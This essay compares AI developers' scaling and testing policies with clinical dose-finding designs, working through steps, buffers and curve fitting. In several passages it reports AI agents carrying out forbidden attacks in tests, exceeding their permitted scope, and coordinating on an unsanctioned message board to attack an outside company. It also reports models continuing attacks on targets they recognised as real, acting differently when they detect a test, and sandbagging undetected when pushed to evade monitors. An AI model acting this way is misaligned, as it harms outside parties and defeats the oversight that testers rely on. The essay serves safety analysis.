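Suppose the threshold is 600 units of effective compute and the buffer is 6x, so the warning triggers at 100. In the worst case, a developer tests at 99 units, sees no warning, and tests again after a 4x step, at 396. The warning now triggers, and the model can still grow 1.5-fold before it reaches 600. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the step so that training could continue safely during testing. With a 4x buffer, the model could already have been at the threshold when testing began.

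If a test gave a warning and the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would switch the safeguards on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and work out whether the test had been designed too cautiously. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and executives would decide whether to delete them. It would then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often.

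Anthropic also expected that more dangerous capability levels might call for tests at every 2x or for a larger buffer. Testing at every 2x would resemble the modified Fibonacci ladder, with large steps at first and smaller ones as the danger grows. Anthropic's evaluation protocol does not explain why the first step should be 4x rather than, for example, 3x.

### OpenAI's 2x and Google's 6x

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2x figure was therefore an upper limit on the gap between tests. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a public summary in which OpenAI promised tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

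OpenAI set no numerical buffer and relied on forecasts instead. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and forecast that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level of cyber risk within six months. OpenAI then stops developing it until safeguards bring the risk down. Such a forecast helps only if capabilities change predictably. thezvi thinks the biggest danger in learning through gradual deployment is that developers fail to foresee a sudden jump. OpenAI published a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025.

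Google announced its own policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). In the first version, Google aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew 6x and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google roughly estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

| Developer | Test after growth of | Other trigger | Buffer | Worst case at the next test |
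|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | Every 3 months | 6x | Two-thirds of the threshold |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | Major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure | Depends on how early the tests give a warning |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x | At the threshold |

The last column assumes that the warning tests work as intended and only effective compute triggers a test. Google's step and buffer were equal, so in the worst case a model would reach the threshold just as the next round of tests began. OpenAI had the smallest step but stated no buffer, so nobody outside the company could calculate how far a model might overshoot the threshold.

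### How long a step lasts

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, a scaling step lasts

months = 12 × log(step) / log(growth per year).

| Growth in effective compute per year | 2x step | 4x step | 6x step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 35x | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 1,000x | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.1 months |

The first row uses the estimate for early 2025 that Forethought took from Epoch AI. The second comes from Anthropic, which estimated in its 2025 policy that training compute had grown 4.2 times a year from about 2018 to 2024 and that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times. Together these factors give about 12x, which agrees with the first estimate. Anthropic then included a further factor of 3, which it called an informal estimate, for improvements made after the main training run.

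The third row describes a possible future. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds in 2025 was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as two years of average growth in one year. Growth of 35x a year comes to about 1,200x over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x.

A developer that tests after a fixed multiple tests more often when progress speeds up, but each round of tests takes just as long. In the same policy, Anthropic wanted to finish a full round of testing and decide how to respond within about a month. At 12x a year, the 1.5-fold margin from the earlier example lasts about two months, which is enough. At 35x it lasts six weeks, and at 1,000x only three, so a model could pass the danger threshold before testing finished.

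At the observed pace of growth, Anthropic's three-month rule would trigger a test before effective compute had risen 4x. The 4x threshold would come first only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year.

This assumes smooth growth, but developers scale in bursts. If a new model will end with ten times the effective compute of the last one, it passes the 4x mark when 40 percent of its compute has been used. Anthropic would then have to test a partly trained model without the fine-tuning that makes the final version capable. In 2023 it promised to fine-tune such models for the tests, and relied on the buffer to cover what the tests missed.

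### What a year of testing changed

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of the tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the testers had not designed their tests to establish the 6x buffer, because they had no way to predict it with confidence. Anthropic thought all these lapses posed minimal risk.

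The problem with the buffer mattered more than the missed deadline, which was trivial. The 4x step was safe only if testers could predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions and on its observation that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. It kept the 4x step but extended the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped the 6x buffer and asked staff for informal forecasts of how a model would do in the next round of tests.

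The new procedure had two stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold in the relevant domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Staff then ran the full tests on models that met the standard. Anthropic required no further testing of other models, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order some.

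The rewrite was stricter in one respect. Under the 2023 rules, a model was cleared as long as it did not trigger a warning on the tests Anthropic had chosen in advance. The rewrite required Anthropic to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. If Anthropic could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

The longer interval, however, allowed steps larger than 4x. Anthropic planned to measure the fourfold rise during the main training run and to track later improvements only by elapsed time, because it had no metric for them. At a growth rate of 12x a year, the six-month limit arrives before the 4x rise. If later improvements add another 3x a year, a model's total effective compute grows 5.9-fold in those six months, compared with 2.4-fold under the three-month rule.

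Anthropic also defined a step of zero, which applied when a model needed stronger security that was not ready. The company would then not train another model of equal or greater capability, defined as 1x or more in effective compute. A large training run would reach that limit early. For example, a run that ends at ten times the previous model's effective compute would match that model after a tenth of its compute.

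One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Smaller scaling steps let a developer test more often, but they do not make ambiguous results clear.

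### What small steps cost

A developer that trains a separate model at every step has to spend compute on all the models in between. If all the growth comes from training compute and each run uses K times as much as the one before, the earlier runs in a long series together use about 1/(K − 1) times as much compute as the last.

| Step | Compute for all earlier runs, as a share of the last run |
|---|---|
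| 2x | 100% |
| 4x | 33% |
| 6x | 20% |
| 70x | 1.4% |

With 2x steps, a developer spends as much on all the earlier models combined as on the final one. With 70x steps, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the earlier models cost almost nothing by comparison. They are less of a burden than their cost implies, because developers can sell them and learn from them.

A developer can also avoid most of the cost by testing a partly trained model, but the result is less reliable. If mid-run tests were as reliable as tests of a finished model, the cost of training would be a weak argument for large steps. The cost of the tests would remain, since each round occupies skilled staff for weeks. In 2023, Anthropic expected to need at least many dozens of hours of work by leading experts on each topic before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

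Competition is the other reason for large steps, and Anthropic has given it more weight with each major revision of its scaling policy. In 2023 the company could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By 2025 it said that it might lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy completely, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

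This argument is stronger against pauses than against regular tests. Anthropic designed its original buffer so that training could continue during testing, and a developer that tests at every 4x increase in scale loses little time to its rivals unless a test finds something.

### Reports instead of steps

The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy replaced tests at fixed steps with Risk Reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It promises one, too, within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither threshold is defined as a multiple of effective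 compute, and none of these duties begins while a model is still in training.

Google made a similar change. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version if the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. To find out, staff check versions of the model after each round of post-training, the stage that follows the main training run.

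Google kept a safety buffer but set no number for it. It may test more often, or lower the level that triggers an alert, if the rate of progress suggests the buffer has become too small. This is more flexible than a fixed multiple and could work better if staff follow the pace of progress closely. But it is easier for outsiders to check whether a company tested at every 6x increase than whether it judged its own buffer correctly.

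Both companies' current rules therefore no longer set a fixed step, but a reporting interval still implies one. The table shows how much effective compute would grow between reports at different rates. The 9x row is Anthropic's example of a normal year, and the 81x row shows the same example after AI has doubled the pace of progress.

| Growth per year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
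| 9x | 1.7x | 3x |
| 12x | 1.9x | 3.5x |
| 35x | 2.4x | 5.9x |
| 81x | 3x | 9x |
| 1,000x | 5.6x | 32x |

At 12x a year, the implied step is smaller than the old 4x whichever interval Anthropic uses. If AI doubled the pace of progress from 9x to 81x a year, the step between half-yearly reports would triple when developers had the most reason to take smaller steps. Extra reports on significantly more capable models would probably shorten some of these gaps, but Anthropic has to decide which models count.

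Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a danger threshold in itself, if AI plausibly caused much of it. To judge this, it compares current progress with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Crossing the threshold calls for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if it has removed important information from the public report. The maximum interval between reports stays at six months.

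A limit on the rate of scaling would close this gap. A developer that reports every half-year could keep each step to 4x by limiting growth in effective compute to 16x a year. Keeping steps to 2x would limit growth to 4x a year with half-yearly reports, or 16x with quarterly ones. If effective compute grows at the estimated 12x a year, a developer could keep to 2x steps by reporting every quarter. At 35x a year, it would have to slow down or report more often.

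### Holding back a run or a release

In their original policies, developers allowed for stopping training but differed in how willing they were to do it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI planned to stop improving a model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards, but described pausing as a last resort. In 2024, Google said it would either pause further development or take other measures, such as more precise tests.

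Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that its risks are contained. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to take a large step. Since April 2026 Anthropic has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

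Google's current rules restrict release more than training. When a model reaches a threshold for dangerous misuse, Google requires safeguards on its use only before releasing it outside the company. Google can continue developing the model if it judges the model's weights to be secure enough.

Anthropic's pause of November 2026 also applied to releases, so it did not by itself limit the scaling step. A developer can keep training larger models and using them internally while releases are paused.

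## Where the assumptions of dose finding fail for AI training

Dose-finding designs rely on several facts about drugs and patients: dose has a single scale, toxicity rises with dose and usually appears within weeks, each DLT harms one person, and the evidence comes from a few dozen similar patients. None of these facts is fully true of AI training, and some of the differences matter much more than others.

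### One number for the dose

A 50 mg dose stays the same from month to month, so investigators can combine results from different patients. But the same amount of training compute can produce very different models, because developers keep changing how they use it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) describes the relationship between compute and risk as highly uncertain and rapidly changing. She criticises laws that single out models by raw training compute, such as the EU AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. One of her examples is Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes much of the recent progress to better data and training methods.

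Effective compute addresses part of this criticism, because Anthropic defined its growth by how much a model's performance improves. Collins and colleagues similarly proposed setting drug doses by the concentration in the blood. But effective compute depends on which tasks a developer uses to measure performance, and developers can use compute in three ways that affect those tasks differently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. At inference, the trained model works out each answer.

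Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a training run's compute. Using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning adds only 9 percent to the total, so a developer counting total compute would record a very small step even if the model became much better at long reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that, on certain benchmarks, reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute.

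Another difficulty is that users can add to the "dose" through inference after the developer has finished testing. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of models on a set of hard science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute could match the larger one, but it needed 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although he describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times.

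He also found that extra inference eventually stops helping and that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so he thinks limits on training compute are still useful. How much inference it takes to make up for less training compute depends on the task. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger had nine times the training compute. It gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark. A developer would therefore need a separate scale for each danger, such as hacking or biological weapons.

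This gap is serious for laws based on raw compute but less so for scaling steps, which need only a rough measure. Still, the error has to be small compared with the safety margin. If a developer's estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction, a planned 4x step could be anything from 2x to 8x, and an 8x step would exceed the 6x buffer in Anthropic's original policy.

### Harm that rises with the dose

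If toxicity rises with dose, an acceptable result at 50 mg means that 33 mg is acceptable too, and a bad result at 50 mg is evidence against 70 mg. Medicine has exceptions, such as when investigators don't know which of several drug combinations are more toxic. Doctors also give some leukaemia patients a small dose of blinatumomab for the first week because it makes the full dose safer afterwards, so the risk depends on the patient's earlier doses as well as the current one.

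Some designs relax the assumption. The partial order version of the continual reassessment method does this for drug combinations, and Thall and Cook's design lets the response rate fall at high doses. Investigators who drop the assumption completely have to treat each dose as a separate drug, which takes many more patients.

In AI, the assumption holds much better for what a model can do than for what it tends to do. Testers compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how often each model solved the company's hacking challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often each model carried out a forbidden attack in a simulation. OpenAI measured how often each went beyond the targets it had permission to work on.

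| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: easy challenges solved | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular: medium challenges solved | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular: hard challenges solved | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular: hardest ("Elite") challenges solved | 0% | 0% |
| AISI: runs with a completed forbidden attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: cases in which the model exceeded its permission | 48% | 0% |

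Capability rose wherever either model had any success, but the two tests of behaviour gave conflicting results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the AISI test, in which the models tampered with simulated software outside the scope of their task. An older model, GPT-5.5, never completed such an attack. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol and reports that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

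AISI switched off the filters that block hacking, and OpenAI ran its permission test without the safeguards it uses in its products, so safeguards don't explain the disagreement. But the tests put models in different situations, and OpenAI was grading its own model. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, in a test based on lessons from a July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked another company. If OpenAI also used those lessons in training, Astra would do best in situations that resemble the incident.

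A dose-toxicity curve fitted to either result would be a poor guide to the next model's behaviour, which depends on how OpenAI trains it. A logistic curve through AISI's figures for Sol and Astra puts the attack rate at about 72 percent after another step of the same size, while OpenAI's permission test suggests a rate near zero.

Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a hacking test, because a faulty set-up had left the test connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how the models reacted to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 also recognised this at first, but then went back to treating the exercise as a simulation. The newest, a research prototype,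 stopped by itself, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone too far. The newest model behaved best, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

The assumptions of dose finding therefore fit the behaviour of AI models poorly. A safe result from a smaller model is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If a model behaves badly, its developer may be able to correct the fault by retraining at the same scale, whereas a doctor has no equivalent way to change how a patient's liver responds to a drug. The assumptions fit danger thresholds better, since developers mostly define these by capability.

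### Sudden jumps in capability

Dose-finding designs also need harm to rise gradually enough for investigators to detect it before it becomes severe. Researchers once disputed whether AI capabilities rise this gradually. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small models lacked and that appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered that much of the abruptness came from scoring that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. In 2024 Hooker concluded that researchers still could not reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

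The average pace of AI progress is fairly regular and much easier to predict than when a model will pass a particular test. AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, although recent models have beaten the trend. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

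Gradual improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps and one failure ruins it. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and a model has the same independent chance of success at each. At 80 percent per step, it completes the break-in about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent in 82 percent. Irregular's results are consistent with this explanation, since Astra improved moderately on Sol in the medium and hard challenges while moving from failure to success on AISI's network.

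Unexpected skill explains only part of the failed forecast. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration error let a model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. No human defenders were watching the network, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

The closest parallel in drug trials is 9-aminocamptothecin, whose moderate side effects gave little warning of dose-limiting ones. AI developers can get earlier warnings by scoring the separate steps of a task as well as the final result, but only if they have identified the right steps.

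### Harm that testers can see in time

Unlike a patient's liver in a clinical trial, an AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its simulations of Astra. Doctors can also miss side effects that appear after the first cycle, but some trial designs already adjust for late toxicity.

Better simulations help somewhat. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated sessions that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. But AISI warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's current methods might not catch this.

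Collecting more data may not reveal hidden harm. If none of 100 independent runs shows harmful behaviour, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is 3 percent. If the test catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 6 percent. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, clean runs set no bound on the rate elsewhere, however many there are.

Monitoring the model's written reasoning can help reveal such behaviour, but OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, though this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol, so a developer could see fewer violations while becoming less able to detect the rest.

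Testers can also miss a capability by giving a model too little time or money to show it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the compute limit changes both a model's measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent, with newer models gaining the most. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. Testers can reduce this error by spending more, but they have no equally simple remedy for a model that recognises the test.

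Medical staff can also notice unexpected harms more easily, because a severe enough reaction usually counts as a DLT even if nobody predicted it. AI testers mostly find the failures their scenarios can bring out. AISI built its simulations partly from earlier incidents, and it calls spotting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

Hidden harm is the most serious gap because every dose-finding design relies on a count of DLTs. If the count is systematically too low, 3+3 escalates too often, and the continual reassessment method fits a curve that underestimates the risk of the next step.

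### Harm limited to one patient

If three patients receive a dose, at most three can have a dose-limiting toxicity. Statisticians also treat the patients' outcomes as independent, apart from the dose they share. The TGN1412 trial showed the danger of assuming independence. Investigators dosed six healthy volunteers within minutes of one another, and all six became critically ill.

Copies of an AI model share the same faults. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 percent chance of causing harm. If the chances are independent, about ten copies cause harm, and almost never more than 25. If the 1 percent is instead the chance of a fault that all the copies share, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy causes harm and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of harmful copies is ten in both cases, but a safeguard that can handle 25 would be nearly useless against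 the shared fault.

The July 2026 incident fell between these extremes. OpenAI was running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They came from several models, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The 700 were a small share of all the agents but more than half of those using the board. This suggests that contact between agents mattered as well as shared faults, and that the harm spread somewhat like an infection.

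The victim was also outside the experiment and had not consented to it, which undermines the reasoning behind a target toxicity rate of 25 percent. Escalation with overdose control minimises a loss that adds up separate errors in each patient's dose, and the incident undermines that approach too. A single AI overshoot could do more harm than any number of cautious steps would prevent.

### Many comparable subjects

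AI developers have far fewer comparable training runs than even a small phase I trial has patients. AISI's results on Zero Energy cover three OpenAI models, each trained differently, which is like a trial with three patients who each received a different drug.

Developers and testers can, however, run the same model many times, so AISI could report that Astra completed a forbidden attack in 29.2 percent of runs. In another test, on 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. The 95 percent interval is roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent and alike.

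They were not. The runs used several models, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Such links reduce the information in a set of runs. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of n runs, then

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation between runs is 0.1, the 122 runs in AISI's test give about as much information as nine independent runs. Even 1,200 runs would be equivalent to just under ten, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The true correlation in AISI's test is unknown, and testers can lower it by giving each run a clean environment.

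Repeated runs of one model, even if independent, are like repeated courses of treatment in one patient. They can give a precise estimate of how often that model misbehaves in one scenario, but estimating how much the next model is likely to differ would require results from many models. A developer who treated 122 runs as 122 patients would therefore be far too confident about the next scaling step.

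### How much of the analogy survives

A defender of the comparison can reply that a developer doesn't need all these assumptions, since it can borrow only part of a dose-finding design. This argument is based on how the designs work, and no experiment has tested it on AI training.

| What a developer might borrow | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Smaller steps as the danger grows | A rough measure of the distance to the threshold |
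| A rule against moving up after a bad test | Tests that reveal the harm |
| A limit on the chance of overshoot | A realistic probability for where the threshold lies |
| Estimating the next step's risk from earlier steps | One scale and a curve that rises along it |
| Error rates calculated for small cohorts | Independent, comparable subjects |

The reply is convincing for the first three rows when the danger is a capability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. Capability mostly rises with scale, and a developer can act on a rough estimate of the distance to a threshold. The reply is much weaker for the last two rows, particularly for behaviour, which can improve or worsen from one model to the next.

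The published operating characteristics of a dose-escalation design apply only to the whole design. For example, the calculated chance that a 3+3 trial moves up from a toxic dose assumes that patients react independently and that doctors see every dose-limiting toxicity. An AI developer that copies the 3+3 rule without meeting those conditions cannot claim the same error rate.

Smaller steps also do not protect against harm that the tests miss. They limit how much a model changes between tests, but a developer taking 2x steps will still cross the danger threshold without noticing, just as one taking 6x steps will, after running more tests.

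## Choosing the next AI training step with each design's logic

Suppose a developer has tested its latest model, found it below a danger threshold, and must decide how much effective compute to use for the next one. Each dose-finding design suggests a rule for that decision. No published work seems to apply the designs to AI training, so the rules in the table are untested extrapolations from how the designs work. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named. Several economists and AI researchers have proposed parts of these rules for other reasons.

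| Design | Rule for the next run | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | Scale up by a fixed multiple after a pass, stop after a fail | A test of the latest model |
| Accelerated titration | Take large steps until the first warning, then small ones | A test that gives a warning well below the threshold |
| BOIN | Look up the step in a table published before training | Test scores and agreed cut-offs |
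| Continual reassessment | Fit a curve to all earlier models and predict the next one | Comparable scores from several models |
| Overdose control | Take the largest step whose chance of crossing the threshold is within a limit | A probability distribution for where the threshold lies |
| Efficacy-toxicity designs | Weigh the next model's benefit against its harm | Estimates of both, on one scale |

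### Rules that use only test results

The 3+3 version combines two existing proposals. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) advises developers to consider increasing training compute by at most a factor of three per step and testing after each step. Smaller steps give testers more chances to notice a new ability while it is only partly formed. The stopping rule comes from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which proposes that a developer pause whenever a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, that other developers pause related work too, and that they all resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

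A 3+3 trial usually finds the MTD by treating patients above it. If a developer's test fails only when a model is already dangerous, the developer also finds the danger threshold by training past it. Scaling by a fixed multiple limits the overshoot, since a 4x step can take a model to at most four times the threshold. But the developer takes the same size step after a narrow pass as after an easy one.

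Accelerated titration deals with this by using a milder signal. The developer takes 4x steps until a warning test triggers, then switches to steps of 2x or less. This works only if the gap between the warning and the threshold is larger than the step. In seven of Simon and colleagues' 20 drug trials, the gap was no larger than a doubling. Nobody has comparable data on this gap for AI capabilities.

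Developers can also run fewer trials with human participants, which are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using public benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help someone cause harm. Researchers would run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passed a preset level. Because the prediction is based on data from older models, it could miss a new kind of ability.

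BOIN's main attraction for AI is that outsiders could check the decision. A developer could publish a table like this one before training:

| Share of 100 warning tasks solved | Next model |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Up to 4x the effective compute |
| 10 to 29% | Up to 2x |
| 30 to 49% | Nothing larger until further tests |
| 50% or more | Nothing larger until stronger safeguards are ready |

Chance can still change the step size. A model with a true success rate of 12 percent will solve fewer than 10 of 100 independent tasks 23 percent of the time, and the developer will then take a 4x step instead of a 2x one. Liu and Yuan could derive BOIN's boundaries because they had a target rate and assumed that patients' outcomes were independent, but the cut-offs in the table above have no such basis.

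The think tank IFP suggests a similar rule for AI systems that automate AI research. Policymakers would set thresholds in advance and, if an activity exceeded one, give companies incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI or making the automation safer.

Even if the table is published, its scores may not be trustworthy. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that companies might make their models underperform on tests. It says auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks.

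### Fitting a curve to earlier models

The continual reassessment method would let a developer use results from every earlier model. Suppose one model solves 2 of 100 dangerous tasks and the next, with four times the effective compute, solves 6. A logistic curve through these points reaches 50 percent after a further 28-fold increase in effective compute. If the second model had solved 10 tasks, the curve would reach 50 percent after only a 6-fold increase. The difference between solving 6 and 10 tasks could easily be chance, so a curve fitted to two models is a poor basis for choosing a large step.

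Low scores make this worse, because models that all score near zero show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the models help, such as part of a worked solution, so that even small models score above zero. They fit one curve to all the results, with β₁C + β₂H + β₃ as its central term, where C is the logarithm of the model's scale and H is the amount of help. More help has the same kind of effect as more scale. They then set H to zero to predict how a larger model will do without help.

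They tested this on a series of models trained in the same way. The best version used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute would score on a set of school maths problems. Its prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. In a safety test, that error would make the next model look less dangerous than it is.

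The method resembles continual reassessment because it uses results from easier conditions to estimate the result in an untried one. But it needs worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help, and commercial models often differ in more than scale.

Other forecasts don't reach as far. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on a task, which made an ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they estimated the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. On four tasks, they could predict this when the ability was still a factor of 4.3, 3.9, 2.3 and 1.9 in compute away. On the last two tasks, a 4x step would have gone well beyond the forecast.

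*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that abilities generally appear at similar stages when researchers repeat a training run, although some runs differ substantially. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests a forecasting system on 18 runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability from appearing. The system gave no false alarms, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a rate of up to 15 percent.

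For safety, a missed warning is usually worse than a false alarm. The survey gives the example of forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text. After a missed warning, the developer trains a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used in a trial run. A developer who relies on the curve's best estimate treats the two errors as equally bad.

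### Limiting the chance of crossing the threshold

Overdose control allows for this difference, but it needs a probability distribution for the threshold. Let T be the factor by which effective compute can still grow before a model reaches it. Suppose the median estimate of T is 10, and log₁₀ T is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is then about a 68 percent chance that T lies between 3.2 and 32. The chance that a step of K crosses the threshold is

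P(T < K) = Φ((log₁₀ K − 1) / 0.5),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a 4x step, log₁₀ K is 0.60, so the chance is Φ(−0.80), or 21 percent. A 2x step has an 8 percent chance and a 6x step a 33 percent chance.

The developer finds the largest step under a feasibility bound by solving the equation for K. A bound of 25 percent allows about 4.6x, and a bound of 5 percent allows about 1.5x. A 1 percent bound gives 0.7x, so the developer should not train another model even as large as the present one. The bound is this strict because the distribution leaves a 2 percent chance that the present model is already past the threshold. If tests could rule that out completely, the three bounds would allow 4.9x, 1.9x and 1.2x.

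Suppose the developer takes a 4x step and a reliable test shows that the new model is still below the threshold. This result rules out the nearest possible thresholds, but the model has moved closer to the remaining ones. The 25 percent bound now allows a next step of only about 1.9x.

If every test is clean, the largest steps the bound allows are about 4.6x, 1.8x, 1.5x and 1.4x. They shrink much as the modified Fibonacci increments do, but the developer's uncertainty sets their size. After four steps, the model has about 17 times its original effective compute. Each step stays within the bound, but the bound does not limit the total risk, and at the start there was a 68 percent chance that the threshold lay below that point.

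These figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution.

| Median distance to the threshold | Standard deviation of log₁₀ T | Chance that a 4x step crosses | Largest step, 25% bound | Largest step, 5% bound | Largest step, 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.5 | 21% | 4.6x | 1.5x | None |
| 10x | 0.25 | 6% | 6.8x | 3.9x | 2.6x |
| 10x | 1.0 | 35% | 2.1x | None | None |
| 3x | 0.5 | 60% | 1.4x | None | None |
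| 100x | 0.5 | 0.3% | 46x | 15x | 6.9x |

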